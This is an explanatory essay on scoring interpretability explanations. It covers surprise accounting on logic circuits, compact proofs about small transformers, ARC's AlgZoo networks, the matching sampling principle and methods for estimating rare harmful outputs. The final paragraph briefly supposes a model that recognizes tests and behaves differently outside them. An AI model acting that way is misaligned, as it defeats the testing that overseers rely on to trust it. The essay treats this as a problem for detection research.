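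Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They do not assign weights to these virtues, so their framework gives no way to decide between a simpler explanation and a more fruitful one. They judged four families of interpretability methods against their list of explanatory virtues and found that most neglect unification and general laws. They think interpretability still needs a suitable definition of simplicity.

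Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the virtues only of explanations that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the explanation describes, step by step, how causes inside the network produce its behavior, so a short formula that only reproduces the outputs does not qualify. In their other paper, they define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate steps of an explanation match the network's activations (the numbers it computes at each layer), so two explanations can predict the same outputs but differ in faithfulness.

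They still think the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarse explanation, but someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a more precise one. The best explanation also depends on the concepts people already have. They account for this by measuring description length as the number of bits an explanation needs given a background theory. An explanation that uses Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, is short for an engineer but longer for someone who has never heard of them and needs the definition too.

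## Surprise accounting, worked through on a small circuit

Suppose a logic circuit has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE, and always outputs TRUE. We can prove this by checking all 2^8, or 256, input combinations. In an appendix to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC argue that an exhaustive proof like this is a valid explanation but a bad one. If each output were a coin toss, the chance of getting TRUE every time would be 2^(−256). The proof leaves the result just as surprising, because it consists of 256 separate checks that all came out TRUE for no evident reason.

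They sketched a score that reflects this:

log2 P(φ given π) − |π|

Here φ is the fact to be explained, π is the argument, P is the probability a heuristic estimate assigns to φ given π, and |π| is the argument's length. Higher scores are better. With no argument, the circuit scores −256. The exhaustive proof raises the probability to 1, so the first term becomes zero, but if each step counts as one bit, its 256 steps bring the score back to −256. A proof with 20 steps would score −20.

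Christiano and his coauthors thought this exact form unreasonable because it treats every step as surprising, although only some steps involve a coincidence. Multiplying out a long expression, for example, adds many lines to an argument, but each line has to follow from the one before. They expected a more sophisticated formula to work in a similar way, but said they did not know how to measure the surprise of an argument.

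They also distinguished explanations from evidence. If a large circuit outputs TRUE on 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always does. It is stronger evidence than any heuristic argument, because sampling, unlike a heuristic argument, can't overlook a relevant consideration. But sampling doesn't show why the circuit behaves this way, and it would work equally well on a circuit scrambled beyond recognition. A short proof has to identify the features of the circuit that produce the behavior. They hoped that a heuristic argument could do the same without providing certainty.

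### Proofs that use a network's structure

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a neural network makes shorter proofs about it possible. They trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the about 17 million possible inputs.

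The networks all work in roughly the same way. Each gives every input number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number increases by one. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. If the two largest numbers are 50 and 45, 50 gets about 480 times as much weight as 45, so the network outputs 50.

Each proof is a calculation that ends in a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and its length is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. These are averages over the 151 networks:

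| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder error bounds | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. The cubic proof relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, and on a theorem that it is enough to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Its length grows with the cube of the number of values each number can take. The sub-cubic proofs also use the way the weights grow. They group all the numbers far enough below the largest one and assume the worst case for them.

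These savings become essential with longer inputs. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, but the cubic proof runs in under two minutes and guarantees 88.4 percent accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. They also found signs that a more faithful interpretation gives a higher guarantee at the same length. Some of the proofs replace the attention scores, which determine the attention weights, with a single simple pattern, and the guarantee was higher for networks whose scores were closer to that pattern. But across all the proofs, more understanding went with lower guarantees, because Gross and colleagues used the extra understanding to compress the network further, and the compression lost information.

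Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a good explanation should improve on the best available combinations of accuracy and simplicity. But this doesn't rank those combinations against each other. For example, the sub-cubic proof takes one-sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof but guarantees 25 percentage points less accuracy, and the method doesn't determine which proof is better.

### Errors that compound

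The guarantees fall so quickly because a proof has to allow for the worst case. In these networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns, what remained looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, whereas raising a number by one changes its score by about 7.

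Multiplying out the matrices shows this, but the shortest proofs have to avoid that multiplication. Their bounds must therefore cover the worst case, in which the errors in the four matrices combine in the most harmful way. One standard method bounds the noise at about 43. Another takes less computation but gives 2,732, roughly six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63, so it guarantees nothing. Methods tailored to the problem brought the bound down to 5.67, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why small errors don't build up.

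ARC concluded that proofs are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof must account for every way in which the parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behavior in question. Proving that structure is absent is generally hard. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, for example, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, suppose one neuron in an image network detects curves and passes the result to a later neuron. To prove anything about the later neuron, one would have to rule out an "anti-curve" detector elsewhere that cancels the first. In a heuristic explanation, one assumes there is no such detector until someone points one out.

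This makes it possible to estimate errors instead of bounding them. Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, did so for a network that picks the largest of ten numbers, treating quantities as independent when they had no known connection. Wu estimated that the network gives the right answer an average probability of 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. The cubic proof guarantees networks of this kind an accuracy of only 91.4 percent. When Wu added random noise to the network's weights, the estimates were too high by 2.5 percentage points on average.

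Later work on proofs has met the same obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's activity at many layers as a combination of features. At each neuron, the proof keeps the feature with the largest effect and bounds the combined effect of the others. In a small network that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for only about 30 percent of the total on average. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80 percent with a modest loss of accuracy. The bounds were informative for some single layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about a whole network. The paper suggests that other ways of dividing the computation may reduce these errors.

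### The rule

In 2024 ARC's Jacob Hilton proposed a score for heuristic explanations that measures both goals in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term corresponds to the length of a proof, but it counts only how often the explanation "worked out" for no apparent reason. A step that follows from earlier ones therefore adds nothing, which addresses the main defect of the 2022 formula. One can also think of this term as the number of free parameters in the explanation. The second term is the code length of the fact under the probability that the explanation gives it, and it corresponds to the tightness of the proof's bound. Hilton notes that the total is very similar to BIC, which adds a penalty for parameters to the code length of the data.

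### The circuit

Hilton's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs. In the top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and a seventh combines those. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines the two halves. Each of the 15 gates is either AND or OR and has two wires leading into it. Any of the 30 wires may have a NOT on it, which reverses its value. The circuit looks random, but it seems to output TRUE whatever the inputs.

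To count surprise, one needs a reference class, the set of circuits from which this one is treated as drawn. Here it contains every circuit of this shape, with each gate equally likely to be AND or OR and each wire equally likely to have a NOT or not. Hilton scores four explanations:

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
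| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The same, plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The same, plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

**No explanation.** The circuit has 256 possible inputs. Without any information about the circuit, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so specifying that all 256 are TRUE takes 256 bits. An exhaustive proof would also have to check 256 cases.

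The final gate is an OR gate, which outputs FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE. If the inputs are independent and equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, the gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each TRUE then has log2(4/3), or 0.415, bits of surprise, and 256 of them have 106.25 bits. The gate could equally well have been AND, so specifying OR adds 1 bit.

Each of the 14 wires in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, which makes 15 pairs. In the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 facts had a probability of one-half, so together they add 15 bits.

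The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree, but less with each layer. At the inputs, each wire always disagrees with its counterpart. In the first layer, if one gate is AND and its counterpart is OR, their outputs always disagree too. If both gates are the same type, their outputs disagree only half the time. For example, two ANDs with opposite inputs both output FALSE if each gets one TRUE and one FALSE. With no pattern yet noticed in the ANDs and ORs, both cases are equally likely, so the outputs disagree three-quarters of the time.

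The first layer changes the correlation from −1 to −0.5. Averaging over the possible gates halves it again at each of the next two layers, so the two wires into the final gate have a correlation of −0.125 and disagree 9/16 of the time. They are both TRUE 7/32 of the time and both FALSE 7/32 of the time, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 25/32. The 256 TRUEs take 256 × log2(32/25), or 91.17 bits.

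**The ANDs and ORs.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven pairs of gates, so this pattern adds 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "A and B" is false exactly when "not A or not B" is true, so the two patterns together make the bottom half the negation of the top half. One half must therefore always be TRUE, and so must the final output. This explanation is also a proof, so nothing remains to be explained.

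Neither pattern lowers the total much without the other. The pattern of NOTs adds 15 bits and saves only 15.08. The pattern of ANDs and ORs would save nothing, because random NOTs would make the two halves equally likely to agree or disagree. Adding this pattern to the fact about the final gate would raise the total from 107.25 bits to 114.25. Someone who added one pattern at a time, and kept only those that clearly lowered the total, would never reach 23 bits.

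This could matter for ARC's plan to start with a generic explanation that has adjustable parameters, such as labels that mark each pair of wires as "same" or "different". A computer would then adjust the parameters gradually to minimize total surprise.

### What the 23 bits measure

Counting circuits confirms the figure of 23. The reference class involves 45 choices, one for each of the 15 gates and 30 wires. If the circuit follows the pattern, the top half determines the bottom half. The 22 remaining free choices are the 7 gates and 14 wires of the top half and the wire from the top half to the final gate. So only 2^22 of the 2^45 circuits fit the pattern, or one in 2^23.

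This is the rarity of the pattern, not of the behavior, because a circuit can always output TRUE even if neither half is the negation of the other. For instance, if the halves were "x1 or x2" and "not x1 or x2", at least one half would be TRUE for every input.

One can calculate how common such circuits are. The final gate has to be OR, and the bottom half has to be TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE. Let p be the probability that a wire and its counterpart are related in this way. At the inputs p is 1/2. For a pair of gates, there are three cases:

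- If both gates are OR, it is enough for one of their two pairs of input wires to be related this way, which has probability 2p − p².
- If one gate is AND and the other is OR, both pairs must be, which has probability p².
- If both gates are AND, the outputs are never related this way.

The second case is twice as likely as either of the others, so the average is (p² + 2p)/4. Applying this three times gives 0.31, 0.18 and 0.098. The final gate is OR only half the time, so we halve the last figure to get 0.049. About one circuit in 20 in the reference class therefore always outputs TRUE, which makes the behavior itself only 4.3 bits surprising. The first row of the table has a much higher figure, 256 bits, because we calculated it as if every output were a separate coin toss, as one would before noticing any structure.

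### When to stop looking

A low total surprise does not show that an explanation is the best one, because there might be a pattern nobody has noticed. Hilton tests for this by comparing the total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the behavior, measured in bits as log2 of one over the fraction of candidates that would have done as well. If the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

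Hilton could apply the test because he had built the circuit. He chose the gates and NOTs of the top half at random, made a negated copy using De Morgan's laws, and joined the two with an OR. This procedure imposes the pattern the explanation describes, and one circuit in 2^23 has that pattern. He concluded that there was no further structure to find, unless a pattern had arisen by chance or his construction was redundant.

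The construction is redundant. Putting a NOT after a gate has the same effect as putting NOTs on both of its inputs and switching the gate between AND and OR. The negation of "x1 and x2" can therefore be written as "not x1 or not x2", as in Hilton's pattern, or as "not (x1 and x2)". If we first move every NOT back to the inputs, which requires only logic and adds no surprise, the halves are negations of each other if the 7 pairs of gates and the 8 pairs of input wires are opposites. The NOTs on the other 7 pairs of wires no longer have to match. With one more bit for the final OR, the total is 16 bits, so 23 is not the minimum even with the same reference class. The 7 extra bits describe how Hilton wrote the circuit and don't help explain why it always outputs TRUE.

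The result of the test also depends on how the circuit was produced. If Hilton had generated random circuits until he found one that always outputs TRUE, he would have needed about 20 tries, or 4.3 bits of optimization. For a circuit found that way, a total of 23 bits would be a reason to keep looking for a better explanation.

The same comparison determines when a lookup table is a good enough explanation. For Hilton's circuit, a table of all 256 outputs is no better than no explanation, because it moves 256 bits from one term of the total to the other. But suppose someone chose the answers to 256 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and a network memorized them. Only one of the 2^256 possible sets of answers is entirely correct, so training had to supply 256 bits of optimization. The table's total is also 256 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If the answers instead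 followed a rule that the network had learned, an explanation using that rule could have a much lower total.

A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the output looks random. If a circuit computed one, Hilton would not expect any explanation of the circuit to do better than treating its output as random.

The examples so far explain a fact that is already known, but people usually want to find out whether a network will ever do something dangerous. Hilton suggests starting with a weaker claim that sampling can support, such as that the circuit outputs TRUE on at least 99 percent of inputs. He thinks the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for this claim, and that explanation implies that the circuit outputs TRUE on every input.

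### How surprise accounting differs from MDL

When a reader asked how surprise accounting differs from MDL, Hilton answered that the two share a basic idea but apply it to different problems. MDL selects a model for a set of data. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, MDL would replace the circuit with a much simpler model that always outputs TRUE. If the model had to consist of AND, OR and NOT gates, "x1 or not x1" would be enough.

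That would summarize the data well, but it would not explain why Hilton's circuit behaves as it does. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given. Explaining a given network is the relevant problem for ARC, because a simpler model that matches the network on every tested input might differ from it on others, and would not show how the network works.

The two methods also treat patterns in the circuit differently. Writing the circuit out takes 45 bits, one for each gate and wire. Using the pattern reduces this to 22 bits, plus the bits needed to state the pattern. An MDL description of the circuit would therefore be up to 23 bits shorter. Surprise accounting instead adds those 23 bits to its total, because they measure how much has to be true of the circuit for the explanation to work.

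## Counting the surprise in small trained networks

Hilton knew what an explanation of his circuit had to contain because he had put the pattern there himself, but nobody chooses the weights of a trained network this way. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks that serve as test cases for understanding a network completely. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. Large language models do such tasks easily, so ARC considers understanding these small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones.

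For ARC, an explanation of a trained network is a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. The estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose among ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10 percent without looking at any weights. ARC turns Hilton's test for when to stop looking into a definition of full understanding, which it says it has when the total surprise of an estimate is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that selected the network.

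### A network with ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through receives two numbers and must output the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, so it reads the numbers one at a time and updates its memory after each. The memory consists of two neurons, A and B, which start at zero and are never negative. After the second number, the network uses A and B to calculate a score for each position, and its answer is the position with the higher score.

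ARC also built a version by hand that is always right, and it is easier to follow. When this version reads an input x, it updates both neurons at once:

A ← max(0, x − A + B)

B ← max(0, −x + A − B)

If the inputs are 5 and then 3, the first step leaves A at 5 and B at 0, and the second leaves A at 0 and B at 2. The network scores the first position as A − B and the second as B − A, so it correctly picks the second. If the inputs are reversed, A ends at 2 and B at 0, and the network picks the first.

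The trained network has weights with the same signs but different sizes. Rescaling its neurons, which does not change its answers, turns the two input weights into +1 and −1. The updates are then

A ← max(0, x − pA + qB)

B ← max(0, −x + rA − sB)

where p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1. The second position's score exceeds the first's by dB − cA, where c and d are positive.

The inputs are x0 and x1. Because the network uses only weighted sums and cutoffs at zero, the difference between the scores is linear within each of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane. In every region it has the form a0·x0 − a1·x1, with both coefficients positive. The network is right if the difference is positive whenever x0 is larger and negative whenever x1 is larger.

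In four of the regions, only one neuron is above zero at the end. For example, if x0 is positive and x1 is well above x0, B is zero and A is x1 − p·x0. Since p is at most 1, A is positive, and the network correctly picks the first position. A similar argument works in the other three.

The remaining two regions contain the line where the inputs are equal, and both neurons are above zero there. The network is right on both sides of the line only if a0 equals a1. Training brought the two coefficients to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11) of each other, so the boundary between the network's two answers is slightly tilted. The tilt is about 1/4,096 of a radian in each region, or 1/2,048 in total. ARC draws both inputs from a standard bell curve, which favors no direction in the plane, so the error rate is the total tilt divided by the 2π radians in a full circle. This gives 1/(2π × 2,048), or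 about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured.

These are the checks that the explanation relies on:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each region with one active neuron | 4 |
| The near equality of the coefficients in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Each near equality adds 11 bits because it holds to within 1 part in 2^11. Rescaling the neurons and deriving the six regions require only logic, so they add no bits. The surprise given the explanation is close to zero because the error rate calculation is essentially exact.

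### Is 40 the right number?

ARC concludes that it can be "relatively comfortable" in claiming a full understanding, because 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that selected the network. Training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, which accounts for more than half of the 40 bits. But ARC did not measure the optimization. If it was 40 bits, only about one random network in a trillion would do as well. The size of the weights gives an upper limit, but ten weights at 32 bits each take 320 bits, which is too loose to help.

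The tally is too high by at least seven bits. Four of those bits come from counting the same facts twice. When only A is active, the difference between the scores is c(p·x0 − x1), so a0 is smaller than a1 exactly when p is below 1, which an earlier check already established. The same duplication occurs in the other three regions with one active neuron.

Another two bits come from the output weights. The explanation checks the signs of all four, but the answer depends only on the difference between the two scores, so two facts are enough: A favors the first position, and B favors the second.

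The last bit comes from the names of the neurons. Swapping A and B reverses the signs of the input weights but doesn't change the network's behavior. Either arrangement would have worked, and finding one of the two is twice as likely as finding a specific one.

This leaves 33 bits. Every network that passes the remaining checks is at least as accurate as the trained one, so if ARC's probabilities for the checks are right, at least one random network in 2^33, or about nine billion, does at least as well. The optimization therefore cannot be more than 33 bits, and ARC's 40-bit explanation does not quite meet ARC's own definition, though the shorter one might. Even 33 bits may be too high, since a network with a slightly larger tilt in one region and a smaller tilt in the other would do as well.

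The probabilities are open to question too. For Hilton's circuit, the reference class was explicit. *AlgZoo* does not say what distribution the weights come from, and a near equality takes 11 bits only under certain assumptions, such as that the ratio of the coefficients was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If it could have fallen anywhere between 0 and 8, each near equality would take 13 bits, and the total would rise by four. (The bits of optimization would also change, since they depend on the same distribution.)

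### From 32 parameters to 432

The explanation of the smallest network amounts to checking its regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs a recurrent network reads, so for longer lists this kind of explanation would soon contain more bits of surprise than there are bits in the weights. It would then explain nothing, like the table of outputs for Hilton's circuit.

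ARC's next network has four neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 percent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and derived two estimates of the network's accuracy that need different amounts of computing. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding, but is less sure than with the smaller network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

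The network with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC does not understand this network. Checking regions is no longer feasible, so the researchers looked for features, which are recognizable quantities that particular neurons represent.

They found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if every number is negative). Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it. Suppose the inputs are 3, 5 and 1. After the 5, neuron 2 holds about 3 and neuron 4 about 2. After the 1, they hold about 5 and 0.

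Neuron 7 holds the largest number minus the latest one, which is 5 − 1 = 4. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the next-to-last input, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. Leaving out the 5 lowers the maximum from 5 to 3, so 5 must be the largest number and 3 the second-largest. Neuron 1 leaves out the input before the 5. ARC extended the idea to a hand-built network of 22 neurons that leaves out each of the ten inputs in turn and is right 99 percent of the time.

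Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that do not break up so neatly. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to those of the hand-built network. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complex neurons.

Many interpretability researchers would count these features as a partial explanation. ARC agrees that they provide some understanding, but calls the explanation incomplete because it does not lead to an adequate estimate of the accuracy. The hand-built network uses the same features, yet the trained network makes nearly five times as many errors, and the account of the features does not predict this difference. The account also assigns no probability to an accuracy of 95.3 percent. The surprise that remains given the explanation is therefore undefined, so the account has no total surprise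 and one cannot rank it against a rival.

### Squared error against compute

ARC also scores an estimate by how close it comes to the truth for a given amount of computing, compared with random sampling. Running the 432-parameter network once takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so testing it on 10,000 random inputs takes about 29 million. The measured accuracy would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computing matches sampling if its average squared error is no larger than sampling's.

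A single estimate might be close by luck, so the error should be averaged over many networks. One way to do this with little compute is to add enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably, estimate the accuracy of each altered network, and average the squared errors. Retraining the network from different random starting points is a better test but takes more compute.

By this standard, the explanation of the ten-parameter network is far better than sampling. It took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to be as precise. The explanation of the 32-parameter network roughly matches sampling. For the 432-parameter network, ARC has challenged other researchers to find any mechanistic method that does as well as sampling, and says it would consider one a major research breakthrough. It expects a full understanding, measured in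 bits, to be harder still.

Several readers tried, and one reported in the comments on *AlgZoo* that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a simple formula. Each holds a multiple of the largest number so far plus a multiple of the second-largest, and the multiples depend on how long ago the largest arrived. The formula accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation in these neurons, though only about 95 percent in some subsets of the data. The reader acknowledged that this was far from a complete explanation by ARC's standards.

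Martin Keane found that removing almost any neuron badly hurts the network's accuracy, so few of them are redundant. He described the memory as following a spiral over time, like the hand of a clock, from which the output weights compute a position. A correction about a quarter the size separates cases in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

Someone replied to ask whether Keane could use this to estimate the accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are above zero at each step. With that pattern fixed, every step is linear, so he could combine the steps into one linear operation for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers might occupy.

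This is closer to what ARC wants, but his formula for the final state uses only the two largest numbers. Keane had also found that the network is always right when the other eight inputs are set to zero, so its errors must come from those eight. Ignoring them would predict an accuracy of 100 percent, not 95.3. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge.

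### The matching sampling principle

The second yardstick comes from a conjecture that Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own size, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling. If the estimator has time for 1/ε² runs of the network, its error should satisfy

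(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

The right-hand side is the average squared error of 1/ε² random samples. An explanation could satisfy the statement as written just by containing the true average, so ARC requires a single explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

The intuition is that a surprising average must have a reason. Suppose a circuit with 100 inputs outputs 1 only 49 percent of the time, when we expected half. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The reason might be that the output depends on only ten of the inputs, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then has to identify the ten inputs, and the estimator can run through the combinations itself. This takes less work than 10,000 samples and gives the exact answer.

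Length therefore has a different role here than in surprise accounting. An explanation can be up to about as long as the network, and it gets no credit for being shorter. Error and computing time can be measured, so there is no need to choose a reference class for counting bits.

ARC uses "mechanistic" informally to mean that an estimator must never treat the cases it has checked as representative of the rest. Suppose an estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for the average output, then checks 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would suggest an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate may rise only to 100/2^n unless the explanation gives a reason for the pattern. Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of the term, although its researchers usually agree on what counts. This approach no longer requires choosing a language for counting bits, but it does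 require a judgment about which methods are allowed.

ARC works mainly with squared error because it is easier to handle and closer to the intended use, estimating how often a network will do something harmful. Squared error also gives researchers a definite target, which an outside introduction, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, welcomes after earlier goals such as the "complete reverse-engineering" of networks.

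### Progress on random networks

Results on the new target so far are mostly for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Its method doesn't run the network on any inputs. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and works layer by layer, calculating the means and correlations of the neurons and more complicated statistics called higher-order cumulants.

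For networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling. With four layers, they did 10 to 100 times better, and with eight, the most detailed versions fell behind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had introduced the general technique in 2022, but its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) credits the new measure with leading ARC's researchers to the adjustments that made the technique accurate. Without two of those adjustments, the error no longer shrinks as the network gets wider.

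Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on these methods. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. One contestant, jamesrahenry, reports in *Predicting a network without running* that purely analytic methods did not compete in that phase. The second phase, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. These should suit analytic methods better, because Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of such methods depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio fell from 1/8 to 1/64, about the same as in the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues' own method did well.

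ARC has also matched sampling on several problems outside neural networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) does this for random logic formulas and the permanents of random matrices, among others. None of these problems involves anything learned, so the estimator does not need to be given an explanation.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano states the bolder belief that, on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with more computing than the best empirical method does. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) examines a related conjecture. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N with N samples, so its sum over N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always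 keeps the corresponding sum finite, which would make it strictly better than sampling. They found such estimators for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle, which only requires mechanistic estimates to do as well as sampling.

Trained networks are harder because the cumulant method relies on most higher-order statistics being negligible. This is true of wide random networks, but training can make particular statistics important. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It expects recurrent networks to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons, even with random weights, because applying the same weights at every step allows structure to build up. The 432-parameter network is trained,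 recurrent and only 16 neurons wide. Wu and colleagues list narrow networks as an open problem even when the weights are random.

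## Why rare behavior earns an explanation few bits

ARC wants to estimate how often a network will do something harmful. If the network behaves well in testing, it may do so on one input in a million or fewer. An explanation of the network's usual behavior can then come very close to the lowest possible total description length even if it leaves out the harmful behavior.

### The arithmetic of rare events

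Suppose a network does something harmful on one input in a million, and an explanation gives the correct rate but not which inputs trigger the harm. Each harmful output then takes about 20 bits to encode and each harmless one about 0.0000014 bits, for an average of about 0.00002 bits per input.

Suppose that describing the mechanism behind the harm takes 40 bits, and that the mechanism predicts exactly when the harm will occur. Adding it to the explanation saves those 0.00002 bits per input, so the total description gets shorter only after nearly two million inputs. If the behavior is common, this takes far fewer inputs.

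| How often the behavior occurs | Bits per input if unexplained | Inputs needed to save 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 40 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 495 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0015 | 27,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000021 | 1.9 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000000031 | 1.3 billion |

In the last two rows, the behavior needs to occur only once or twice for the mechanism to save as many bits as it takes to describe. But even one occurrence of a catastrophe is too many. If testers run the network a million times and see no harm, an explanation that gives the harm a probability of one in a million leaves a total of just 1.4 bits of surprise. Adding the mechanism would lengthen the explanation by 40 bits and save at most 1.4.

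The result also depends on how many inputs the fact covers. For Hilton's circuit, the fact was that all 256 outputs are TRUE. A circuit with 40 inputs has about a trillion input combinations, and leaving a behavior that occurs on one in a million of them unexplained adds 23 million bits to the description. A 40-bit mechanism that explains the behavior is then well worth adding. But a mechanism behind behavior on half the inputs would save about 47,000 times as much, so a search that starts with the largest savings would find the rare mechanism late, if at all. Nobody can check every possible input to a large language model, so in practice the facts come from samples.

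Squared error, ARC's other measure, has a similar weakness. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^(−12). An estimate from a million random samples would do no better on average, so an estimator that always answers zero does at least as well as sampling with up to a million samples.

For this reason, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) scores estimates with a different formula. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the loss is

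p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. When the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of one in a billion has a loss of 992, and an estimate of one in a thousand has a loss of 5.9. But coding with the estimate of one in a billion wastes less than 0.00001 bits per input.

This formula gives an infinite loss to an estimate of exactly zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities as low as one in a billion, proposes a family of scores that can handle zeros. Users have to decide how much a rare event should count, since they can penalize underestimates more than overestimates and give extra weight to the rarest events. The scores rate only the estimate, not the length of the explanation behind it.

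### Choosing the fact to explain

When we don't know whether a model will ever do some bad thing, Hilton suggests explaining a weaker claim that samples support, then checking how likely the bad thing is according to that explanation.

This works for Hilton's circuit. If the fact to be explained is only that at least 99 percent of the outputs are TRUE, the total is 241 bits with no explanation and about 95 bits with the explanation that the final gate is OR. The full pattern still takes 23 bits, the lowest total of the explanations he considered.

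Description length may not work so well for judging explanations of a trained network. Testers need about three million harmless samples to be 95 percent confident that the rate of harm is below one in a million. Under an explanation that allows harm at exactly that rate, it takes 4.3 bits to encode the fact that all those samples were harmless. An explanation that rules out the harm saves those 4.3 bits, so its total description length is lower only if the explanation itself is less than 4.3 bits longer. The samples therefore give hardly any reason to find out whether the harm is impossible or merely rare.

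Hilton also suggested an approach that resembles fine-tuning. The first step is to look for the best explanation of the model's average loss, which should require a detailed account of its general behavior. The second is to adjust that explanation using an objective that emphasizes the rare event. One reader compared this to conditional Kolmogorov complexity, since explaining the rare event adds only the bits that the general explanation lacks. For example, if the general explanation already describes how the model recognizes a test, adding "behaves differently outside tests" might take 10 bits instead of 40. Hilton said ARC was considering objectives other than surprise accounting for the second step.

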